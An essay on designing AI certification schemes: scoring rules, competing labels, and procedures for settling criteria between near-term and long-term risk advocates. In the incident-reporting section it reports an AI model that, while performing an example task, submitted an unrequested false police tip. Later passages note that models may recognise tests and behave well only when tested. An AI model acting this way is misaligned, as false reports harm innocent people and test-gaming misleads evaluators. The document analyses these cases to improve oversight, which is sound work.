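Companies do not apply for a grade, so they cannot hide a bad one, which is an advantage over voluntary certificates. But reviewers see less than an auditor would, because they rely largely on public information and a survey. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These included Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, the three companies with a failing overall grade. Some of their low grades may reflect secrecy as well as bad practice, although a buyer has reason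 to be wary of either.

Frequent ratings also help. Between the winter and summer editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The reviewers criticised four leading companies for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. If a certifier checked only once a year, a company could have kept its certificate throughout such a change.

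### Letting the applicant identify the risks: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must have a procedure for identifying its AI risks, assign people to deal with them, keep records and correct problems. The company identifies the risks itself, and an outside certification body checks whether its management system meets the standard.

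Suppose the hiring-software vendor lists discrimination and privacy, while the developer of a general-purpose model lists cyberattacks and loss of control. Both can hold the same certificate. This flexibility is useful because a single list would suit one of them badly, but a buyer cannot tell from the certificate which risks the company examined, how much risk it accepted or whether its product is any good.

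The Schwartz Reisman Institute observed that early drafts of management standards for AI either deliberately left the meaning of "responsible" open or defined it in detail that might not match what society wanted. With an open definition, each company decides which risks to put first, and neither rejected job candidates nor the potential victims of a cyberattack take part in that decision. A buyer can partly make up for this by asking to see the company's list of risks.

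Zeltser recommends checking whether a vendor holds both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, because the first concerns the company's management and the second concerns the agent. This is sensible, but a vendor could hold both without anyone having measured whether its hiring agent selects men and women at similar rates.

### Three products and three rules

A hypothetical example shows how the designs differ. A certifier has scored three general-purpose AI products from 0 to 100 on protection against near-term and long-term risks. Product A scores 90 on near-term risks and 30 on long-term risks, B scores 65 on both, and C scores 30 and 90. The pass mark is 60. In this example the scores are accurate, though real tests may not be this exact.

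The certifier could take a weighted average. If near-term risks have a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, then long-term risks have a weight of 1 − *w*, and the averages are:

- A: 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 60*w*
- B: 65*w* + 65(1 − *w*) = 65
- C: 30*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 60*w*

A reaches the pass mark of 60 only if the weight *w* is at least 0.5, and C only if *w* is at most 0.5. B passes at any weight. The certifier could instead require at least 60 on both scores, or issue a separate certificate for each.

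| Rule | A (90, 30) | B (65, 65) | C (30, 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 70% weight on near-term risks | 72: pass | 65: pass | 48: fail |
| Average, equal weights | 60: pass | 65: pass | 60: pass |
| Average, 30% weight on near-term risks | 48: fail | 65: pass | 72: pass |
| At least 60 on both | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Separate certificates | Near-term only | Both | Long-term only |

#### Averages

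An average lets a high score make up for a low one. With a 70% weight on near-term risks, a product with a near-term score of 90 would pass even if its long-term score were zero, because 0.7 × 90 = 63. The buyer would see the same certificate on it as on B.

Equal weights are a compromise that may please neither side, because each can point to a certified product that it considers dangerous. People who worry most about catastrophes see A pass with a long-term score of 30, and people who worry most about discrimination see C pass with a near-term score of 30.

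Averaging scores makes sense when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A student who is weak in history but strong in chemistry may still deserve a place at university. But a model's fairness to job candidates does not compensate people whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack the model helped carry out. The people who benefit from the fairness may be entirely different from those harmed by the attack.

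#### Minimum scores

A minimum on each score prevents this kind of trade. The certificate then means that the product scored at least 60 on both. It does not show how far above 60 the product scored, so B looks the same as a product that scored 95 on both. If the certifier publishes only passes, the buyer also cannot tell that A failed on one score and was excellent on the other.

This rule displeases the vendors of A and C, and some of their customers. An employer that uses the product offline to compare job applications might reasonably prefer A, which is much better than B on near-term risks. The minimum can also lead vendors to shift effort from one kind of protection to the other. If A's vendor can trade near-term for long-term protection point for point, it can score 60 on both and pass. But its near-term score would fall by 30 points, and a campaigner against discrimination could fairly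 complain that the certificate had made the product worse.

Also, some criteria do not apply to every product. A criterion about AI takeover, for example, does not apply to a tool that only sorts job applications. The certifier can mark such a criterion "not applicable", but then vendors have a reason to claim that inconvenient criteria do not apply to them. It is safer for the certifier to use facts that an assessor can check, such as which model the product uses and what actions it can take, to decide which criteria apply, and to record the decision on the certificate.

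#### Separate certificates

With separate certificates, the buyer can see the strengths of both A and C, and only B earns both certificates. The buyer still cannot see that A's near-term score is 25 points higher than B's. A missing certificate is also ambiguous, because the vendor may have failed the test or never taken it.

Some people will object that A should not have any safety certificate while its long-term score is 30. This objection is strongest when the same product can cause both kinds of harm and buyers tend to look for only one certificate. Others will find two certificates too complicated. But issuing separate certificates is the easiest of the three rules to defend to people who disagree about priorities, because neither side has to accept the other's weights.

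#### The same rules applied to real grades

The AI Safety Index shows how much these choices could matter. On its grading scale, a B- is worth 2.7, a C 2.0 and a D+ 1.3. A certifier could set the pass mark at C and use only the grades for current harms and existential safety.

With equal weights, Anthropic would average (2.7 + 1.3) / 2 = 2.0 and just pass, despite its D+ on existential safety. Every other company would fail. If the certifier required a C in both areas, no company would pass. With separate certificates, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each get one for current harms, and no company would get one for existential safety.

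A certificate that nobody can earn has some value as a warning, but companies will not pay to apply for it. The certifier would be tempted to lower the pass mark to D, and then the same three companies would qualify in both areas. A certificate for a D would be misleading, because the reviewers called the companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". Publishing the low grades instead avoids this temptation, because a rating can be useful even when every company does badly.

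### The costs of having several labels

Narrow certificates can fit particular circumstances closely, which is why Wijen recommended standards for narrow niches. Separate scores on paper do not capture this advantage. Cihon and colleagues worried that the Danish label covered so many subjects that companies would struggle to comply with it and explain it to outsiders. But having several labels also creates problems, and research on environmental labels gives some idea of what to expect.

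#### Shopping for an easy certifier

Applicants can shop around when two or more schemes certify the same thing. Suppose three honest certifiers test for discrimination, and each has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a faulty product. If their mistakes are independent and the vendor can keep its failures secret, applying to all three gives it a 1 − 0.8³ chance, or about 49%, of getting at least one certificate.

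Auditors' competition for repeat business can also lower standards. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on how companies protect customers' data.

In *Competing Environmental Labels*, Fischer and Lyon (2014) model a market where an environmental group and an industry association each offer a label. They found that the two labels together can produce less environmental benefit than the environmental group's label alone, even if both are perfectly accurate. This is because some companies that would have met the stricter standard settle for the easier one.

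Adding an easier label can raise or lower the total harm prevented. Suppose, as an invented example, that four AI companies would meet a strict standard if it were the only one, and each would prevent 10 units of harm, for a total of 40. Then an easier label appears that prevents 4 units per company. Three of the four switch to it, and *n* companies that had no label join them. The new total is 10 + 3 × 4 + 4*n* = 22 + 4*n*, which is 38 with four newcomers and 42 with five. The easier label therefore helps only if the harm prevented by newcomers is greater than the extra harm allowed by companies that leave the strict standard.

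Shopping for the easiest standard is a much smaller problem when certificates cover different risks. A vendor cannot substitute an easy test for hiring bias for a demanding test of whether its system helps with weapons, as long as buyers know the difference. If one scheme issued both certificates and set a single standard for each risk, applicants could not shop for an easier standard within that scheme.

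A single certifier has drawbacks too. AIUC, which has a commercial interest in the matter, warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If everyone uses the same test and it misses a fault, every certified product may have that fault. A compromise would be for several assessors to apply the same criteria, with the certifier, rather than the applicant, choosing who assesses each product.

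#### Confusion

Buyers can learn from a label only if they know what it requires. The Schwartz Reisman Institute warned that without clear common objectives, buyers will not be able to compare AI certificates.

In *Label Confusion*, another theoretical paper about environmental labels, Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) showed that even slight uncertainty about a label's standard can greatly reduce its value. When a product with a poor reputation has a label, consumers suspect that the label is easy to get. Having more labels makes this worse, because there are more possible reasons why a company chose a particular one.

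If the model carries over to AI, the companies that most need to prove themselves would gain the least from certification. An unknown start-up with a fair hiring tool might pass a strict test, but employers might assume the test was lenient. A well-known company could make a weak label more credible by adopting it. These predictions come from models of markets, not observations of AI buyers. Large companies with expert purchasing departments may be harder to confuse than shoppers, but small employers are probably more like shoppers.

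#### A narrow badge that buyers take for a general one

The last drawback arises even with only one label. The IEEE's website quotes Peter Weinelt, a deputy director general of the City of Vienna, who says that data security and data protection must come first when using AI, and that the city therefore "had our program ethically certified" (IEEE). A resident who hears that a programme is "ethically certified" will probably imagine something much broader than data security and data protection.

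Sellers of certificates encourage the broad reading. BSI's advertisement, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, promises to help companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC was more careful in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, where it told regulators that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, but buyers are much more likely to read the advertisement.

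Separate certificates make this problem worse unless buyers can see what is missing. Product A's vendor will display its near-term certificate and not mention long-term risks. The certifier can prevent this by making every certificate list all the risks the scheme covers, each with one of four results: passed, failed, not tested or not applicable. A's certificate would show a pass for near-term risks and a fail for long-term ones. Vendors would dislike displaying a fail, and some would not apply. The certifier could let them choose "not tested" before the assessment, but not after seeing the result.

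A narrow name on the badge itself, such as "Tested for hiring discrimination, 2026", would inform even an employer who reads nothing else.

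## Agreeing on criteria when stakeholders disagree

With separate certificates, neither side has to accept the other's weights, but someone still has to write the criteria for each certificate and divide the assessors' time between them. Cihon and colleagues advise designers to consult widely and "carefully reconcile" what they hear, but this advice gives no method for doing so. People who disagree about priorities can start by looking for criteria they all want. Where they find none, they can agree on a procedure for deciding and set a date for reopening the decision.

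### Baum's two new factions

In 2018 Baum proposed that AI experts stop sorting themselves into presentists and futurists. He thought a more important division was between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for the benefit of society. Kate Crawford, who worries about racist software, and Nick Bostrom, who worries about superintelligence, would both be societalists.

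Baum suggested three activities that would help with near-term and long-term AI at once:

- Social norms. If it became normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, more of them would work on those effects and fewer would resist. Baum would begin with near-term issues, which researchers find easier to take seriously. The habit might last until today's long-term AI is near-term, and some researchers might come to care about future generations.
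- Technical research that applies to any AI. Baum's example is a 2016 paper in which Dario Amodei and colleagues listed ways to prevent unintended harm. The paper discussed near-term systems, but Amodei thought that the same problems would arise in advanced ones, and people in both factions praised it.
- Policy. Writing rules for current AI teaches lawyers and officials about the technology and creates government jobs for people who understand it. Some rules could also be general enough to outlast changes in AI, such as a requirement to choose the design that is more beneficial to society.

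The first two activities could give a certification scheme more assessors and better tests. The general rule would not help, because an assessor cannot check whether a design is "more beneficial to society" without knowing which benefits count. The realignment doesn't settle the scope of a certificate either, because most people who argue about scope are already societalists, and Baum accepts that societalists will always disagree about which effects to focus on. Baum compares this to ordinary politics, in which opponents look for shared interests, trade favours and compromise.

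In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division into two camps a mistake and wanted more attention paid to the connections between near-term and long-term issues. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes some of them. Surveillance and job automation may become more disruptive as AI improves, and a society already in turmoil would be more vulnerable to the dangers of advanced systems.

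Such connections help a committee when they lead to a single criterion. A log of everything an AI agent does, for example, would help an assessor investigate both an unfair decision and a break-in. But many tests have only one use. The ratio between women's and men's selection rates does not indicate whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

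People can support the same rule for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement and used the idea in the 1990s to explain how judges with conflicting philosophies can agree on a ruling. Stix and Maas apply the idea to AI policy and credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

They set two conditions. The underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody is likely to resolve it soon or because the parties don't have time to work through it. There must also be an urgent practical problem that the parties share. A committee writing criteria for a certificate could then proceed as follows:

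1. Write down the question it is setting aside, such as how much future people's interests count.
2. Propose a rule specific enough for an assessor to apply.
3. Ask each member whether they would support the rule for their own reasons, without asking them to accept anyone else's.
4. Ask each member what change to the rule would make them withdraw their support.

The last step adds to Stix and Maas's proposal to address a weakness they identify, which is that these agreements can be brittle. People who have never discussed their reasons for agreeing do not know when those reasons will lead them to disagree. Knowing each member's limit would not prevent a breakdown, but it would make one less surprising.

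Another weakness is that the agreement may end a useful argument too early. Two groups might settle on policy X when a few more months of discussion would have led both to prefer policy Y. This is a real danger for AI certification because Field's survey found that people who disagree about catastrophic risk often disagree about how AI works, and evidence could change some of their minds. Stix and Maas also acknowledge that proposing such an agreement assumes the problem is urgent and the disagreement intractable, and that others may dispute both assumptions.

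The agreement can also be too vague to guide anyone. Stix and Maas contrast a principle, "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", with a concrete policy, a "certification scheme for AI products with safety tests X, Y, Z". The policy gives much better guidance, but it leaves open which risks the tests cover, which is what the stakeholders disagree about. If X, Y and Z all test for discrimination, people who worry about catastrophes gain nothing. A committee should specify the actual tests before it announces an agreement.

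Stix and Maas support their case for cooperation with examples from other technologies. A public quarrel between two experts in 2003 made nanotechnology look hopelessly divided, which may have reduced the field's influence on policy. Scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences did better. They agreed on concrete goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty. These are only a few cases, chosen to illustrate the point. The missile scientists also had an easier task than a certification committee, because they shared one clear aim and did not have to divide a budget.

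### Three criteria that both sides might accept

Incident reporting, access for independent assessors and protection for staff who raise concerns are good candidates for an agreement of this kind.

| Criterion | Reason to accept it if near-term harms come first | Reason to accept it if long-term risks come first | Where agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | One complaint proves little, but many together can reveal discrimination | Small failures can warn of larger ones | What counts as an incident, and who may read the reports |
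| Access for assessors | Vendors hold the records that would reveal bias | Developers hold the models and logs that would reveal dangerous behaviour | What assessors may see, and when |
| Protection for staff | Employees may see a biased result that the company never publishes | Employees may see a danger before release | Which concerns qualify, and whom staff may tell |

#### Incident reporting

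Brinsa describes an incident that both sides would want to know about. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it found a Philadelphia police tip form and submitted a false report of having seen someone near the scene. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. People who work on present harms will think of the innocent person whom such a tip could put under suspicion, while those who worry about loss of control will notice that the model took an action that nobody had asked for and that its list of forbidden actions had not covered.

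Discrimination seldom happens as a single event. If hiring software advances 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, there may be no particular day when something went wrong. Under a rule that requires companies to report "events", they would report the false tip but not the bias. The scheme could fill this gap by also requiring regular statistics, but then the near-term side would be asking for something the long-term side has less reason to support.

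The two sides may also disagree about what to publish. Rejected candidates need public reports to sue. A biosecurity researcher may want to keep a report confidential if it explains how a user got a model to help with a virus. The scheme could disclose that such an incident happened and restrict the details, as long as someone other than the company decides what to withhold.

#### Access for independent assessors

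"Access" means different things to different assessors. A bias auditor needs several years of hiring records, including candidates' sex and race, but may not need to see inside the model. An assessor who tests for dangerous capabilities needs the model before its release, sometimes with the safeguards off, and does not need the hiring records. A company could grant one kind of access, refuse the other and still advertise that it "gives independent assessors access".

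Giving an assessor hiring records or a model also creates a risk of leaks. Hiring records are private, and leaking them would harm the people the audit is meant to protect. A leaked model could reach the criminals the test is meant to stop. The criterion therefore has to list what the company must provide for each test and how the assessor must protect it.

#### Protection for staff who raise concerns

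Employees on both sides have gotten into trouble. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google described her departure as a resignation. On the safety side, whistleblowers filed a complaint in 2024 about OpenAI's restrictive agreements.

Agreement becomes harder when the scheme has to define a protected concern. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. Discrimination in hiring is often illegal, but releasing a model that its own engineers consider dangerous may not be. A criterion that copied the usual legal wording would therefore protect an employee who reports biased software better than one who fears a catastrophe. Wider wording, such as "a good-faith concern about serious harm", would cover both. Companies would probably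 resist it, because almost any disagreement over a product could qualify, and staff might reveal trade secrets.

An assessor can check part of this criterion by reading employment contracts and asking what happened to people who complained. A lack of complaints is hard to interpret, because the company may be well run or may have scared its employees out of complaining.

### Whether shared criteria are only the cheap ones

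A critic could say that these three criteria are easy to accept because they demand so little, and that they don't test for the harms each side cares about most. A vendor could report every incident, admit every assessor and protect every whistleblower while selling software that discriminates, and a developer could do the same and release a model that helps people make weapons.

The critic is right about the gap, but not all of the criteria are easy for companies to accept. Companies have resisted giving access in particular, as auditors in New York found. Most of the tests that either side wants also require access. If a bias campaigner and a biosecurity researcher jointly win a right of access, both will be better placed to argue for their own tests, even if they never agree about anything else.

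The greater danger is that the scheme's managers, relieved to have an agreement, stop there and sell a certificate for "ethical AI" that rests on three rules about company procedure. The certificate's name should match its criteria, for example "Reports incidents and admits independent assessors".

The two sides can then bargain. Suppose an assessor has 100 hours for a general-purpose model and the shared criteria take 40. An adequate test for discrimination takes 25 hours and one for help with weapons takes 35, so the remaining 60 hours are just enough for both. The campaigner can accept the weapons test in return for the biosecurity researcher accepting the discrimination test.

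Dividing the 60 hours equally would look fairer, but it would give the bias auditors 5 hours more than they needed and leave the weapons testers 5 hours short. An unfinished test may be worth very little, so it is better to bargain over whole tests. If the two tests together needed 80 hours, no bargain could fit both into the budget, and the parties would have to raise the fee or let someone decide which test to drop.

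### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Before voting, a committee can separate disagreements about the size of a risk from disagreements about the politics of discussing it. Two members who argue about a criterion for loss of control may differ on how likely loss of control is. Or they may agree on the likelihood, but one may object that talk of AI takeover helps companies look powerful. Better forecasts could narrow the first disagreement but not the second.

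Risk managers in ordinary companies usually estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and then choose among four responses. A certification scheme has an equivalent for each:

- Tolerate the risk: list it on the certificate as something the scheme does not cover.
- Treat it: add a criterion that reduces it.
- Transfer it: require the applicant to carry insurance.
- Terminate the activity: refuse to certify any product that carries the risk.

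The list gives opponents more options than including or excluding a criterion. A member who thinks loss of control is unlikely might refuse to spend 35 hours testing for it but agree to have the certificate state that nobody tested for it. The estimates can come from a panel such as the one in the Delphi study, as long as the committee remembers that specialists tend to rate their own subjects highly.

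Some stakeholders will reject even a joint chart of risks because they regard the choice of what to measure as political. They have a point, since a chart that measures severity in deaths will make discrimination look trivial, however carefully the committee fills it in. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who campaign about existential risk are not natural allies of those who work on existing harms, and someone who shares that view may see a joint chart as a concession. The committee can openly discuss who benefits from including a risk and who chose the measure of severity, but it should keep that discussion separate from estimating the risk, so that a member's dislike of a company does not lower the estimate.

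### Three procedures for deciding

When bargaining fails, the parties need a procedure that the losers will accept. Forestry, technical standards and democratic reform offer three well-developed models.

| Procedure | Who decides | Who is absent | Who can block | How capture can happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Stewardship Council | Members in environmental, social and economic chambers | People with no organisation to speak for them | Any one chamber | An interest group gets its allies into another chamber |
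| ISO | National standards bodies | Groups that cannot pay for years of meetings | A little over a quarter of the national votes | Companies fill the national committees |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents chosen by lot | Foreigners, children and people not yet born | Whoever commissioned it, by ignoring the result | The organisers choose the question and the experts |

#### Chambers: the Forest Stewardship Council

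Environmental groups, timber companies and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, regardless of size, and within each chamber members from the richer North and the poorer South each hold half of the votes. A motion needs a majority in every chamber.

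An AI scheme could copy this with one chamber for groups that represent people harmed by existing AI, one for researchers on catastrophic risk and one for companies that make or buy AI. Suppose a test of whether an AI system helps with weapons is supported by 60% of the 50 members in the first chamber, 90% of the 30 in the second and 20% of the 400 in the third.

- If every member had one equal vote, the test would get 30 + 27 + 80 = 137 votes out of 480, or 29%, and would fail.
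- If each chamber had a third of the votes, support would be (60 + 90 + 20) / 3, or about 57%, and a simple majority would pass it.
- If the test needed a majority in every chamber, the companies would block it.

Equal chambers prevent the largest group from winning by numbers alone, but the veto still lets companies block any criterion they dislike. Designers may want the veto anyway, because a voluntary scheme needs applicants and companies can choose not to take part. The veto would probably favour criteria that companies find tolerable. The other two chambers would each have a veto as well, so the scheme might end up with only the shared criteria.

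Research on the FSC's results is mixed. In 2015 Daniela Miteva and colleagues compared certified logging areas in Indonesia with similar uncertified ones and estimated that certification had reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points. In 2018 Allen Blackman and colleagues found no significant effect on deforestation in Mexico. In 2024 Joeri Zwerts and colleagues reported that camera traps in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo recorded more large mammals in certified logging areas than in uncertified ones. These studies are evidence that opponents who share power can run a scheme that sometimes works, but none of them tests whether sharing power through the three chambers is the reason.

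The American timber industry's trade association responded to the FSC in the mid-1990s by creating its own label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Fischer and Lyon's model of competing labels predicts that a less demanding rival can reduce the total benefit by drawing companies away from the strict label. But Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that unfavorable public comparisons with the FSC had led the SFI to tighten its rules. An AI scheme that gave real power to critics of the industry would probably face a rival too, and it should publish its criteria in a form that is easy to compare.

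Critics can also leave. Greenpeace International gave up its FSC membership in 2018 because it thought the scheme protected forests too unevenly across regions. Departures like this are a useful warning to buyers, but they also weaken the chamber the group belonged to.

#### Consensus: ISO

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which co-published the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, works by consensus. It defines consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned, and does not require unanimity. A committee must try to resolve objections, and its leaders judge whether any that remain are serious enough to stop the draft.

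National standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI, then vote on the draft, with one vote each. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 40 bodies vote, 11 can therefore defeat it.

Consensus works well when everyone gains from having some common answer, such as the size of a shipping container. It works less well when one side prefers no rule, because that side can keep objecting. A committee that wants to finish will be tempted to replace the disputed criterion with general wording that nobody opposes. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each company to identify its own risks, as one might expect from such a process, though there may have been other good reasons for that design.

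A large AI company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, which an organisation of rejected job applicants probably can't afford. Companies can also recruit allies. In 2007 about 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it voted on whether Microsoft's document format should become an ISO standard. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote after finding that one participant had voted twice. ISO approved the format the following year.

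#### Selection by lot: a citizens' assembly

In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly on frontier AI, the most advanced models. In a typical assembly, organisers choose about 100 residents by lot, adjust the selection so that age, sex and region match the population, and pay them. The members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss what they hear and vote on recommendations.

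An assembly's members have no career in either research community and no product to sell, so they could be well suited to dividing an assessor's 100 hours among possible harms. They would be poor judges of whether a particular test works and would have to rely on experts, whom the organisers choose. An assembly that heard from five researchers on AI takeover and one on discrimination might put takeover first even if every witness was honest. The competing sides should each choose some of the witnesses.

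Random selection can miss small groups. If a minority makes up 1% of the population, a random assembly of 100 people has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of including none of its members. Biased software often harms such groups. Organisers can reserve places for them or invite their representatives to give evidence.

People who are not yet born cannot help choose certification criteria. Researchers on long-term risk often speak for them, but nobody elected those researchers. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some participants in a planning exercise to argue as if they were residents in 2060. An assembly on AI certification could do the same, although participants would still be guessing what future people would want.

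An assembly's influence also depends on whoever commissions it. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, however, the government weakened or dropped many of the proposals made by a 150-member climate convention. A certification scheme that consults an assembly should commit beforehand to adopting the result or publishing its reasons for refusing.

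### Who are "we"?

On 14 October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called for AI certification at a summit in Dublin. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports his warning that the year's incidents with AI agents were minor only because current systems are not powerful enough to do major damage, and that bigger ones could come within a year or two. According to Brinsa, he wanted certification to be proportionate to the risks "as we see it".

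Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, translates the phrase as "los riesgos que detectemos" ("the risks that we detect"). It quotes him asking for a process that can adapt quickly to wherever the technology goes. He also wanted an international body to set the standards, flexibly enough that regulation would not hold back innovation.

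The two versions differ slightly. If "we" must see a risk, how much it counts depends on somebody's judgement, whereas if "we" must detect it, a risk that nobody has tested for will count for little, which would reward companies for obstructing tests. In both versions, "proportionate" is an incomplete instruction until someone decides who must see or detect the risk.

Hassabis had outlined a more specific plan that summer. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in July that he wanted the United States to create a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, explained that the proposal was based on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers' fees fund FINRA, and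 a government agency supervises it. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) added that Hassabis had discussed the proposal with government and the leaders of other AI laboratories.

These people know a great deal about advanced models, and the incidents Hassabis mentioned are a good reason to involve them. But they are a narrow group whose companies make the products that the body would screen, and a body led by one country would make decisions for people in all the others. They may also know much less about what happens to a rejected job candidate than about what happens inside a model. Aristegui Noticias names a similar group of prominent guests at the Dublin summit: a European commissioner and executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

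In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has often criticised AI companies, welcomed the July plan, particularly its reference to independent technical experts. He warned that governments and large companies should not make these decisions alone, partly because the US government was considering taking a stake in AI companies, which would give it an interest in their success. Independent experts would reduce this conflict of interest, but they would not settle the dispute over priorities because they disagree about that as much as anyone.

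A reader who replied to Marcus warned that if the testing procedure is fixed in advance, companies will train their models to recognise the tests and behave accordingly. Brinsa wants criteria published in advance, because otherwise "dynamic certification" could become "private negotiation" between a company and its certifier. A scheme can satisfy both of them by publishing what it will test and the pass mark beforehand, keeping the questions secret until after the test, and then releasing them so that outsiders can check whether they were fair.

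Who sets the criteria matters more for Hassabis's plan than for most certificates. An employer who distrusts the hiring scheme can ignore it, but under Hassabis's plan a developer would need the body's approval before releasing a model, and the people affected by the model could not ignore the body either. The more power a certifier has, the stronger the case for giving seats to groups that neither build AI nor profit from it.

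### Reopening the decision on a fixed date

The side that loses a dispute over criteria is more likely to stay in a scheme if it knows when it can try again. Cihon and colleagues recommend several ways to keep criteria up to date as AI changes. The same measures can keep a disagreement from becoming permanent.

Criteria about people and institutions need the fewest updates. Principles such as fairness apply to society in general and will probably outlast any particular kind of AI. A scheme can also train developers in ethics and influence a company's culture even though nobody knows what problems they will face. Cihon and colleagues also mention boards that would review AI research for its effects on society, as university boards already review experiments on people. These criteria can stay in place for years, but tests for particular capabilities need expert review, expiry dates and a budget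 for research because they go out of date sooner.

#### What a dated review should record

Suppose that in January 2027 a committee of 12 votes 8 to 4 against a test for loss of control, because models may recognise the test and behave well only for that reason. The committee should record this objection in its minutes, along with the evidence that would answer it. The majority might, for example, agree to reconsider if researchers could suppress a model's signs of suspecting a test and show that it behaved no worse. The four who lost would then know what to work on and could return with results in January 2028.

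The review would work the same way for near-term harms. A committee might refuse to require a test for discrimination against disabled candidates because vendors lack the necessary records. The EU's recent amendments may let vendors collect those records. If a change in the law does so, the test's supporters can ask for a new vote.

Without a written record, a committee's majority can change its reasons for opposing a test every year. It might first call the test unreliable and then, once someone has improved it, too expensive. Both objections may be sincere, but a committee that has written down its first reason will at least have to explain why it needs another.

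How often criteria are reviewed should depend on their subject. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which is reasonable for criteria about company management but far too slow for tests of AI agents. Those tests probably need a review every year, and another whenever a serious incident reveals a risk that the criteria don't cover.

#### Who gains from an expiry date

An expiry date, or sunset clause, shifts the power to block from a criterion's supporters to its opponents. Suppose the same committee needs seven votes to pass any motion and is split six to six over an old criterion. If the criterion has no expiry date, it stays, because its opponents are one vote short of removing it. An expiry date would make it lapse, since its supporters could not get the seventh vote needed to renew it.

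Cihon and colleagues suggest a clause that would end the whole scheme, not just one criterion. This would prevent neglect, but it would also let six members threaten to end the scheme, including the criteria both sides support, unless they got their way. It would be safer for each technical criterion to expire separately and for the shared criteria to continue until a majority removes them.

#### Paying for the losing side's evidence

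A right to return with new evidence does little for people who cannot afford to produce any. Cihon and colleagues propose a research budget so that the people running a scheme know how to update its criteria when the time comes. If a scheme issued 1,000 certificates a year at $5,000 each and set aside 5% of the fees for research, it would have $250,000 a year. That might pay for a careful study of hiring records but would cover little testing of the most advanced models, so the scheme would need other funders for that.

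If the majority controlled the research budget, it could spend everything on improving its existing tests. To prevent this, the scheme could reserve half the budget for risks that the certificate does not cover and let the members who lost the vote propose the projects. An independent reviewer should still check the quality of the research, since those members have an interest in a particular result.

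The reviewers also need some independence. Cihon and colleagues noted that, under the Danish label for IT security and data use, a single organisation that depended on certification fees would set the criteria, review applications and carry out audits. Such an organisation loses income whenever it makes the criteria harder to meet. A separate panel, with members chosen by each side for a fixed term, could decide on changes without that conflict of interest.

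Companies need to know how a change in the criteria will affect them. The scheme can let a vendor keep its certificate until the normal expiry date and then assess the product under the new criteria. Each certificate should show the year of its criteria, so that a buyer in 2028 can see that a product passed the 2027 tests and look up what the scheme has added since.
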